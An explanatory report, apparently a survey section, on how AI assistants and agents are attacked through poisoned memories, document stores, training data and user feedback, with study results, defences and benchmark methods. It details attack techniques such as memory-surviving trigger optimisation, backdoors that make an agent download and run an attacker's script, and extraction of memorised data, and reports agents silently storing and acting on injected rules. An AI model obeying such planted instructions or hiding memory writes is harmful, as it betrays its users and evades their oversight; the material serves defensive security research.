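Pulipaka and colleagues tested each condition separately. They built 700 pairs, each matching a document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, with a false memory. In 500 pairs the memory was meant to change how the assistant talks or what it believes about the user, and in 200 it was meant to change what an agent does. They developed one reusable payload template by having one model propose versions and another explain why they failed. They then tried the template on six models with both ways of writing memories, and counted an attempt as successful only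 if the saved memory kept the attacker's meaning.

For the 500 conversational goals, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 99.8% of attempts when it wrote its own memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant of the six models, saving it in 64.2% of attempts. Using a separate memory manager lowered the rate for all six, to 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and 13.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The wording of the payload also made a large difference. An earlier method, which put the false memory in a fake user review, worked on GPT-5.5 in only 4.2% of attempts.

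For the later sessions, the researchers used 400 of the goals, placed each false memory among harmless ones and removed the original document. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory. The table gives the results for agent actions when the request was related and a model selected the memories.

| Model | Saved by the model's own tool | Saved by a manager | Retrieved later | Acted on once retrieved | All three stages, with a manager |
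|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | 63% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95% | 82% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95% | 89% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | 3% |

The last column multiplies the manager's saving rate by the rates for the two later stages. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 this gives

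$$0.465 \times 0.96 \times 0.79 \approx 0.35, \qquad 0.055 \times 0.94 \times 0.60 \approx 0.03$$

Most of the gap between these two models comes from the first stage. Once a false memory was stored and in the context, even Claude acted on it in 60% of related tasks.

The researchers' own end-to-end figures for these tasks run from 3.0% to 66.0%, close to the range in the last column, but the two may not measure the same thing. Their lowest end-to-end figure for conversational goals is 41.0%, which would be impossible if a manager did the writing, since Claude's manager saved only 13.6% of those memories. Their figures probably combine writing by the model's own tool with retrieval by a manager. If so, multiplying the stages gives 79% for GPT-5.4, well above their maximum of 66.0%, so this method can overestimate the risk.

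The attack succeeded much less often when the user's request was unrelated to the false memory, for example a request for a recipe when the memory is about exported files. Retrieval fell to between 3% and 18%, and end-to-end success was at most 5.0%.

Pulipaka and colleagues also took attacks that had succeeded in the main experiment and tried them on the real websites, where they planted the memory in 24 of 25 cases on ChatGPT and 24 of 25 on Claude. This confirms that the experiment resembled the real products, but 96% is not an estimate of how often a new attack would work on them.

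### Hidden writes and trained attackers

An attacker also does better if the user doesn't notice the assistant saving a false memory. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the assistant saved the false memory, didn't reveal this in its reply, and later acted on the memory. Their benchmark, WhisperBench, sends one malicious email among harmless ones through a real mail server. The assistant reads the inbox either when the user asks or on a schedule while the user is away.

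Simple handwritten payloads never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers then trained a model to write the emails, rewarding it for payloads that worked on their own stand-in agent. On 56 new cases, with one email each and no retries, the attack succeeded end to end 87.5% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 71.4% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the check was scheduled, and 75.0% and 48.2% when the user asked for it. These rates somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because the researchers started with 200 cases and kept only the 108 in which inserting the false memory directly changed GPT-5.4's behaviour.

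The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ greatly between these two studies. The goals and the agent software also differed, so the comparison is loose, but some of Claude's resistance to Pulipaka's template is probably due to the template itself. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tried informally to get Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex to overwrite their own memory files after reading outside content, and found that such attacks "do not trivially succeed". That is consistent with the failure of the handwritten emails, but it is weak evidence about how a trained attacker would do.

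*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) seems to contradict this. A fairly plain hidden request got a rule into memory in 66.9% of attempts on Claude Code and 73.7% on OpenClaw, but the researchers ran Claude Code with DeepSeek and Qwen models, not with Claude. Agents saved the rule much more often from plain text (91% to 99% of attempts) than from PDFs (62% to 67%) or images (48% to 55%). The researchers suggest this is because an agent has to open a PDF or image with a tool, and is more likely to treat the tool's output as untrusted.

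Users may not notice the later stage either. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 288 cases built around decisions such as who should receive a reimbursement. In two-thirds of them, the rule for making the decision came from outside content. When the agent had stored such a rule, it followed the rule in 59% to 76% of later tasks. In 56% of tasks, it followed the rule, finished the user's task and showed nothing odd in its working. These rates exclude cases in which the agent never stored the rule. The set-up also made storage easier than usual, because the user's own request told the agent to adopt a workflow convention.

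### An ignored instruction can still end up in memory

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, found that an injected instruction can enter an agent's memory even when the agent doesn't follow it. They put a payload in one tool result, let the agent continue with ordinary tasks over many sessions, and compared five memory systems. The agent carried out the instruction at once in 4% to 26% of runs, but the memory system stored at least part of it in 61% to 100%. In this benchmark, each memory system processes a record of the whole session after it ends, including the tool results, whether or not the agent obeyed the instructions in them.

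Huang and colleagues report a similar gap. When Claude Code ran on the model Qwen3-Max, it leaked data during the first session in 6.4% of attempts but stored the rule in 61.7%. The rules applied to future tasks, such as creating a calendar event, so the agent had little to act on straight away. A monitor that checks only for bad actions in the first session would miss most of these attacks.

An agent can refuse to follow a malicious rule and still leave it in memory. Gadgil and colleagues planted malicious rules in the memory files of Claude Code and Codex, ran each agent through several sessions, and checked whether the rules were still there. One rule told the agent to add code that printed the user's private login key. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in all ten runs but never deleted the rule. GPT-5.2 deleted it in all ten and GPT-5.5 in eight. When the rule was to recommend a particular credit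 card, Opus recognised it as a probable injection, ignored it, and asked the user whether to delete it.

Asking is reasonable, since these are the user's files, but the next session may run on a weaker model, for instance because the user is close to a usage limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the login-key rule in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second ones, apparently because the first session had left the malicious code in the project and the agent took it for an existing convention. These percentages are rough because each is based on ten trials, and even zero successes in ten is consistent with a true rate of up to about 30%.

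None of these experiments shows how often an agent refuses an instruction from an outside document and then stores it anyway. Gadgil and colleagues started with the rule already in memory, and the *MemoryDojo* figures don't separate refusing an instruction from overlooking it.

### Do poisoned memories fade?

The write equation never removes a memory, so poison might last indefinitely. Huang and colleagues tested this by running up to five harmless tasks between the attack and the task that should trigger it. They saw no consistent decline in success, but their figures suggest some decline. In all eight combinations of agent and scenario, the attack succeeded less often after five harmless tasks than after none, and the average success rate fell from 80% to 67%. If the harmless tasks had no effect, all eight results would fall by chance only about once in 256 times.

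*MemHarmBench* found a similar result. Among cases that had stored the rule at the start, GPT-5 followed it in 70% at first and in 60% after four unrelated sessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 62.5% to 50%. For each model, nine attacks that had worked at the start stopped working, and three that had failed began to work.

Yang and colleagues followed agents for up to 60 sessions, and their results help explain the fading. In four of the five memory systems, the poison affected fewer tasks over time, and most of the four also retrieved it less often, as the false memory competed with a growing number of harmless ones. In the fifth system, Letta, which keeps a small core memory permanently in the context, the poison affected about 15% of later tasks throughout.

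The researchers then filled each memory with about 50 earlier conversations before the attack. The poison had less effect in every system and none in Letta, perhaps because the existing memories kept it out of the core. But rare effects still added up in a system called Memora, where the poison influenced only 5% of later tasks but at least one task in 45% of runs.

How long a poisoned memory lasts depends mainly on how the assistant reads its memories. A rule in a file that loads every session doesn't have to compete with other memories to be retrieved. A rule that the assistant must search for may go unused for months and then be retrieved when the user asks about a related subject.

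A poisoned memory can also create copies of itself. When an agent retrieves a false rule and acts on it, the memory system may record that action as a new memory. When Yang and colleagues used an optimiser to improve their payloads for each system, between 37% and 63% of the poisoned retrievals included such a copy. Deleting the original entry would not have removed these copies.

### Memory poisoning outside the laboratory

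In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported in *Manipulating AI memory for profit* that websites were advertising by planting recommendations in assistants' memories. Brand preferences are a good target because a planted one looks like one the user might really have. Pulipaka and colleagues found that commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to plant in memory and that data theft was harder. In tests by Gadgil and colleagues, GPT-5.5 never followed the login-key rule but recommended the planted credit card in all ten single-session trials.

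In the research around CoSnitch, a web page planted instructions in Microsoft Copilot's memory, which shows that a commercial assistant can be open to the same kind of memory write. Gadgil and colleagues describe two other cases, both involving malicious software. In a demonstration by Cisco, a malicious code package changed Claude Code's global memory files and so affected every project, even after a restart. Anthropic has patched that route. In a campaign reported by the security company Snyk, attackers used malicious skills from the registry ClawHub to poison agents' memory files. In both cases the attacker got the victim to install something, so defences against hidden text in documents would not have been enough.

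Users can also poison their own assistants without any attack. Many people copy ready-made instruction files for coding agents from public repositories, and anyone who does so adopts every rule in the file.

### Poisoned document stores

Assistants that search a company's documents to answer questions, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), have the same weakness. PoisonedRAG, an early attack of this type, showed that adding a few optimised documents to the collection can control the model's answers.

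AgentPoison extended the idea to agents and added a trigger, so that the poisoned entry is retrieved only when a request contains a certain phrase. In one of its scenarios, a poisoned memory could make a driving agent stop abruptly. AgentPoison assumed that the attacker could write directly to the database, which is less likely for someone's private memories than for a shared company wiki that any employee may be able to edit. For public collections, the experiments on the retrieval barrier showed that a short optimised string can be enough to bring a hostile text into the top five results.

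A memory system is harder to poison than a document store in one respect. A store usually keeps documents word for word, while a memory manager extracts what seems important and rewrites it, which can remove a trigger or separate it from the false claim. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, designed an attack to survive this. They word the trigger and the false claim as one connected statement, so that the manager keeps them together. They also make the trigger resemble a name, because models tend to copy names unchanged when they rewrite a text. Finally, they choose a trigger $\tau$ that makes this quantity small:

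$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conc}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \big\lVert E(T(\tau, s_i)) - \mu_\tau \big\rVert^2$$

$T(\tau, s_i)$ is the $i$-th of $B$ sample texts containing the trigger, $E$ is the embedding model that turns each text into a vector, and $\mu_\tau$ is the average of these vectors. A small value means that texts containing the trigger have similar vectors, whatever else they are about. The vector of a later request containing the trigger is then close to that of the poisoned memory. A separate term keeps these vectors away from those of ordinary texts, so requests without the trigger don't retrieve the memory.

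The attack succeeded in up to 95% of cases, depending on the type of agent and memory system. Filters for unnatural text and automatic paraphrasing did not stop it. It is particularly suited to assistants that build up one memory for a whole group, such as an agent in a Slack channel. An attacker with a single compromised account could plant the poisoned memory in conversation and affect what the agent tells all the other members.

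### Instructions not to remember outside text

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to form memories from outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a plain warning to this effect, a longer version refined by an optimiser, and marking, which wraps outside text in labels that identify it as untrusted. They tried each defence against the original attack and one adapted to that defence. The table shows how often the model still saved the false memory for conversational goals, with the original attack first.

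| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Plain warning | 96.8% / 93.2% | 94.6% / 90.4% | 86.6% / 98.8% |
| Optimised warning | 0.0% / 2.6% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 6.2% / 64.6% |
| Marking | 69.6% / 84.0% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 4.8% / 3.2% |
| Plain warning and marking | 16.0% / 26.4% | 1.8% / 2.6% | 3.4% / 3.0% |

The optimised warning seemed very effective until the attacker adapted, after which Kimi K2.6 again saved most of the false memories. Marking remained more effective on GPT-5.5 and Kimi but did little for GPT-5.4. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, all these defences kept the rate at or below 0.2%, and on Claude Sonnet 4.6 all but the plain warning brought it to zero. An organisation would therefore need to test a defence on the model it uses.

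The adapted attack sometimes did worse than the original. Against DeepSeek V4-Pro with marking, for example, it succeeded in 67.4% of attempts, compared with 78.8% for the original. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the adapted attack's success rates don't show the most an attacker could achieve.

Warnings also fail to stop an agent from following rules already in its memory. Huang and colleagues put a reminder before and after each request, telling the agent to get the user's confirmation before saving outside rules or acting on stored ones that might disclose data. On Claude Code, the reminder cut the storage rate for rules in PDFs from 83.3% to 6.7%, but for rules in plain text only from 96.7% to 84.4%. Once a rule was stored, the agent followed it in 96.7% of cases with or without the reminder, presumably because it took the rule for the user's own wish and saw nothing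 to confirm.

### Detecting poison before it reaches memory

Scanning documents before the assistant reads them avoids relying on the assistant's own judgement. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the best scanner, built on the small open model Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 out of 1 at locating the payloads. Probes that read a model's internal activations, trained on as few as 125 documents, had more than a 95% chance of ranking a random poisoned document above a random clean one. Such probes require access to the model's internals, which most customers of commercial assistants don't have.

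The researchers tried their adapted attack only against the warnings and marking, not against the scanner or the probes. Those two defences would probably do worse against a determined attacker. DataSentinel, a general injection detector, missed 92% of the emails that Zhang and colleagues' trained model wrote, even though the model had not trained against it. AgentDoG, which reviews an agent's whole record of actions, missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% on Claude Code. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, saved the false memory in 49% of cases.

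### Source labels and user review

A memory system could store the source of each memory along with its text. The assistant could then use a supplier's brochure as evidence of the supplier's prices but never as a source of rules about where to send files. This approach is based on the distinction in *MemHarmBench* between supplying information and having the authority to set rules. Models seem to use such details when they have them. Agents stored a malicious record's rule 20 percentage points less often when the researchers changed one field so that the record was no longer marked as applying to the current task. However, that field described the record's scope, not its author, and an attacker could fill it in correctly.

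The software would have to add the source labels, because a label the model writes can be wrong in the same way as the memory. It would also have to copy each memory's label to any new memory based on it. Otherwise, the copies that Yang and colleagues observed would count as the assistant's own experience, and the stranger's rule would lose its label the first time the agent followed it.

User review is another option, and even a weak form helps. Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to the user's request that asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the attacker's rate of complete success fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false memory in 68% of cases, but its reply usually revealed this. The user would then have to notice and delete the memory. On Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the attacker still succeeded in 23.2% of cases.

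A stronger version would have the software hold every new memory until the user approves it. This doesn't depend on the model's honesty, and users can readily spot a preference they never expressed, though they are less likely to catch false bank details for a supplier. Frequent requests also wear people down, as with the tool approvals that many users set to "Always Allow". The software could ask only about memories that come from outside content or set a rule for future actions. Nobody is there to answer during scheduled tasks, so those memories would have to stay unused until the user comes back.

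## What can go wrong when a model is trained on outside or company data?

A user can't delete a backdoor that a model learned in training the way they can delete a poisoned memory they find, because the backdoor isn't stored as a separate entry. Training on private text also creates a privacy risk even without an attacker, since the model may later repeat that text to someone who has no right to see it.

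Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large, mostly public collection. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller set of examples to follow instructions or do a particular job. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on its own support tickets.

### How a poisoned example works

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on past support tickets and the replies to them. An attacker has slipped in some examples in which the ticket contains an odd product code and the reply tells the customer to turn off their virus scanner. Training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

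$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is a ticket, $y$ is the reply that goes with it, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to that reply. The sum includes the poisoned pairs, so the model can lower its loss by making the bad reply more likely when the code is present. The clean examples do little to discourage this, because none of them contains the code. The result is a model with two behaviours, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write as

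$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is the trigger, $p^t$ is the behaviour the attacker wants and $p^b$ is the normal one.

Ordinary tests measure only a model's normal behaviour, since testers don't know the trigger and are unlikely to type it by chance. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), poisoned versions of a model averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean version averaged 58.3%.

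### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that the percentage of training data an attacker controls is the wrong measure of what a poisoning attack requires. Earlier work on pretraining had assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model.

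In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and trained three models for each combination, 72 models in total.

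Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (a short word in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The researchers measured the gibberish by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

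With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. In a separate test, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned documents again mattered more than their percentage of the training data.

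A backdoor that only makes a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, but it doesn't give an attacker any data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

### A backdoor that runs an attacker's code

Hu and colleagues tested a much more harmful behaviour, though on smaller models. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so they don't have to decide in advance what the attack will do.

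The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at Anthropic might type in an ordinary request. For 92.7% of requests containing the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. It never did so on a standard set of clean requests.

This result came from poisoned documents that stated the rule in plain prose, for instance in a programmer's note about a routine fix. Documents that imitated an agent's conversation, and so resembled the attack, achieved only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean data easily overwrites a pattern of replying but does not remove a false belief. Plain prose is also harder for a filter to recognise.

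As in the tests of memory leaks, the figure is much higher than the chance of success on a single attempt because it covers repeated attempts. If every request were equally vulnerable, 92.7% over 32 attempts would imply a success rate of about 8% per attempt. If some requests are more vulnerable than others, the average rate must be higher. Even 8% would be serious in an agent that encounters the trigger every day.

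The attack also needed far more than 250 documents. From the figures Hu and colleagues give, 0.1% of the data is roughly 500,000 documents. When they cut this to 2,500, the command appeared on 1.4% of requests in 32 attempts. They ran this test only once, using a rare string as the trigger, and that trigger had an average success rate of just 10.5% even with the full 0.1%. The file-path trigger might need fewer documents, but the 250-document result shouldn't be taken as an estimate for attacks of this kind.

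Larger models were more vulnerable in these experiments. The attack success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for a milder attack, in which text planted in public discussions made models favour one name over another. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. A slight preference may be easier to train away than a rule with a trigger. Commercial models are far larger than any of these, so neither trend reliably predicts how vulnerable they are.

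### What a fixed count means for a company

The 250 documents in the study averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens in total. As a share of the largest pretraining dataset, and of a company's fine-tuning set of 100,000 items, the same number of documents gives

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%, \qquad \frac{250}{100{,}000} = 0.25\%$$

A larger share of poisoned examples doesn't necessarily make the attack more effective. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A company therefore can't expect to weaken such an attack by adding more clean data.

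The larger share of poisoned items makes a defender more likely to come across one. Someone who reads 1,000 random items from the company's set has a 92% chance of seeing at least one poisoned item. In the pretraining dataset, the chance would be about 0.16% if all the documents were of similar length. The reader would still have to recognise the poisoned item, which is easy with gibberish and much harder with a plausible support reply.

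### Four routes to an enterprise assistant

Anyone can publish a web page that a developer may later collect for pretraining. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, enough to poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. The 2026 survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites a cost of about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of captioned images. These figures concern getting material into a dataset. Anthropic considers that a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of poisoned documents.

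A company can also import a backdoor by downloading a base model or an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from malware hidden in the model's files. Ordinary scanners can look for malware, but a backdoor in the weights contains no malicious code. Testing the model before adapting it may not be enough either. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger, so the bad behaviour appears only after the company trains the model further.

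Fine-tuning on tickets and emails exposes the model to text from outsiders. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studied attacks that add 10 to 50 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. The model then inserts the attacker's chosen name or sentence whenever a user gives it a certain kind of task, such as writing a short poem, even though the request contains no trigger phrase.

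In that experiment the attacker wrote both the requests and the answers, whereas someone who sends a support ticket writes only the request. If the company trains the model to produce its staff's replies, the outsider would have to get the staff to write something harmful. The outsider has more control if the company trains on entire email threads, because the model then learns to produce the outsider's text too. The outsider could also use a prompt injection to influence an assistant that drafts replies, and the company might later train on those drafts.

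Users can poison a model through their feedback when a vendor uses ratings as a reward in training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user with no special access could change a model for everyone. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the user can write a prompt that sometimes yields a false claim, then upvote the answers that contain it and downvote the others. Training on these votes makes the model more likely to repeat the claim elsewhere. The researchers used this method to plant invented facts, fake financial news and a tendency to write insecure code.

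Many vendors promise business customers not to train on their data. This closes some of the routes, depending on the contract.

| Route | What researchers have demonstrated | If the vendor doesn't train on the customer's data |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters that they pretrained themselves | Still applies, because the vendor's model learned from web text |
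| Downloaded model or adapter | Backdoors in many models with public weights | Still applies if the company or vendor builds on such a model |
| Fine-tuning on outsiders' tickets and emails | Backdoors from examples written for the test, not from real tickets | Applies only if the company fine-tunes a model itself |
| User feedback | One user changing a model's facts and coding habits | Still applies if the vendor trains the same model on other people's feedback |

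A backdoor could be especially damaging in a personalised assistant because attackers could use it to steal private data. Hu and colleagues give the example of *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), in which a backdoor makes an agent use its tools to send out stored user data.

### Private data in the weights

A model has memorised a passage if it gives that exact sequence of words a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a common test gives the model 50 tokens from a training document and checks whether it produces the next 50. If the model samples its words at random, the chance of an exact match is

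$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} p_\theta(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

where $z_t$ is the $t$-th token of the document. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it reproduces the passage 61% of the time. At 90% per token, the chance falls to 0.5%, but someone who tries 200 times still has a 64% chance of getting the passage at least once.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, with each estimate specific to certain models and methods. Models memorise more when they are larger or when a passage is repeated in the training data, according to earlier work summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an attack on a commercial product, in which early versions of ChatGPT output long stretches of training data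 when told to repeat a single token many times.

A model can seem to reproduce memorised training data when it hasn't. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) got Llama 2 13B to reproduce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same method produced a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained, because the model was copying text already in the prompt. A sound test therefore compares results on training text with results on similar text the model has never seen. When a vendor keeps its training data secret, *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) accepts a long, nearly exact copy as evidence of memorisation, since a model is extremely unlikely to produce one by chance. A leaked phone number is weaker evidence because it is so short.

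Fine-tuned models can leak their training examples very easily. Bullwinkel and colleagues prompted 12 backdoored versions of a small Microsoft model with only the marker that opens a user's turn. Many of the outputs closely matched fine-tuning examples, mostly poisoned ones but some clean ones.

Fine-tuning a model on company files could undo the company's access controls. An assistant that searches files can check whether the user may read each one, but a fine-tuned model has the same weights for everyone. If the company in the Copilot sketch had trained a model on its restructuring file, the model might reveal the layoffs to Brenda even after someone corrected the file's permissions.

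Deduplication, which removes repeated passages from the training data, reduces the risk because repetition increases memorisation. It is particularly useful for email, where each reply may quote the whole thread, so one confidential sentence can appear dozens of times. It doesn't help when the model memorises a secret that appears only once.

Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect the trained model. During training, the software caps each example's influence on the weights and adds random noise. Formally, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, a training procedure $M$ must satisfy

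$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every set $S$ of possible trained models. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give more privacy, but they require more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, including an email can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely as it would have been without it.

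This guarantee weakens quickly with repetition. If the same secret appears in ten emails, the factor becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so deduplication is still worthwhile. For the same reason, a guarantee for single examples offers no useful protection against 250 poisoned ones.

### Keeping poison out of the data

Hu and colleagues recommend that developers prefer trusted sources, give less weight to anonymous web text and screen for poisoned examples. A company can do more with its own data, because it can record who wrote each ticket, email and reply. It could then keep outsiders' text out of the answers the model learns to give. If it later finds a bad example, it can look for others from the same source and retrain without them.

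A filter that removes a share $r$ of poisoned documents forces the attacker to plant more. For 250 to survive, the attacker needs

$$\frac{250}{1-r}$$

which is 2,500 for a filter that catches 90% and 25,000 for one that catches 99%. That may deter someone who has to get each document into a company's ticket system, but a web publisher can generate thousands of pages cheaply. Reaching 99% would also be difficult when the poison is ordinary prose about file paths. Souly and colleagues describe a method by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model a response to a prompt that never appears in the training data, so a filter can't search for it.

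### Finding a trigger in a finished model

Memorisation can help a defender, because a backdoored model tends to memorise its poisoned examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that gets the model to output fragments of its training data, using 510 different sampling settings, and collects recurring phrases. It then tries these phrases as triggers and looks for three signs of a real one: the model largely ignores the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes much less likely. Finally, it checks whether the best candidates change the model's behaviour.

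The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to output a fixed hostile sentence, and five of six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although with so few tests the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 25%. Users can run it without knowing the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance, and part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. But the scanner needs the model's weights, so a company that rents a model through a vendor's interface can't run it.

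It is also designed for fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the underlying idea on a backdoor that responded to users who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and found no method that exposed every backdoor. Three methods that adjust a prompt step by step to provoke the bad behaviour never found the planted trigger, though they found other strings that made the model misbehave. Trying about 24,000 candidate tokens and ranking them by effect worked wherever the backdoor was effective. But the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, so this shows only that a defender could recognise a trigger, and whether they could find an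 unknown phrase remains untested.

A company that fine-tunes a model has an advantage over these defenders because it can compare the result with the original model. Sun and colleagues compare the two models' predictions on 141 kinds of task and select the three where the predictions differ most. They then look for words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the original's. This method can expose poison that has no trigger phrase, and it worked across many of their 216 poisoned models with few false alarms. It can't find a backdoor that was already in the original model, or one that affects a task not on the list.

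### Can later training remove a backdoor?

Standard safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models and failed to remove them with further training on good examples, training with rewards or training on hostile prompts. Training on hostile prompts also made the backdoors harder to detect. The agent that Hu and colleagues poisoned went through three rounds of clean training. Its success rate, again over 32 attempts, was 92.0% after the first round, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

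Some backdoors fade with further training. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text in the language-switching test, the attack's success slowly declined, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a specialised method that attacks the model's internal activations during training and removed backdoors more effectively, even without knowledge of the trigger. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether the removal worked. If a company introduced the backdoor through its own fine-tuning on bad data, it is safer to return to the original model and retrain without the suspect examples.

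## How often do these attacks succeed, in tests and in real use?

Published success rates for prompt injection range from below 1% to above 90%. Much of this spread comes from differences between the tests. Some researchers report the share of all attempts that succeeded, while others report the share of scenarios in which at least one of several hundred attempts worked. Tests also differ in whether the attackers could adapt and whether any defences were on. Evidence from real use is more limited, because most of it records the malicious instructions people have planted, not what assistants then did.

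### How a test works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents with simulated accounts for office work, banking, travel and team chat. It includes user tasks, such as counting the user's appointments for today, and injection tasks, such as emailing the user's Facebook security code to an outside address. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly write it, such as in an email that the agent reads for the user task.

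The researchers then paired each user task with each injection task for the same accounts. The office accounts had 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, giving 240 pairs, and the four sets of accounts had 629 pairs in total. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that there are now more than 900 pairs.

After each run, a short program checks the accounts to see, for example, whether the email was sent. A language model could do the checking with less preparation, but an injection that fooled the agent might fool that model too.

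AgentDojo produces three scores. Usefulness is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Usefulness under attack is the share of pairs of a user task and an attack in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of those pairs in which the agent fully achieves the attacker's goal. The last two scores may not add up to 100%, because an agent can fail at both tasks. A filter that shut the agent down whenever it received a suspicious email would bring the attack success rate to zero, but any attacker could then stop the user's work by sending such an email.

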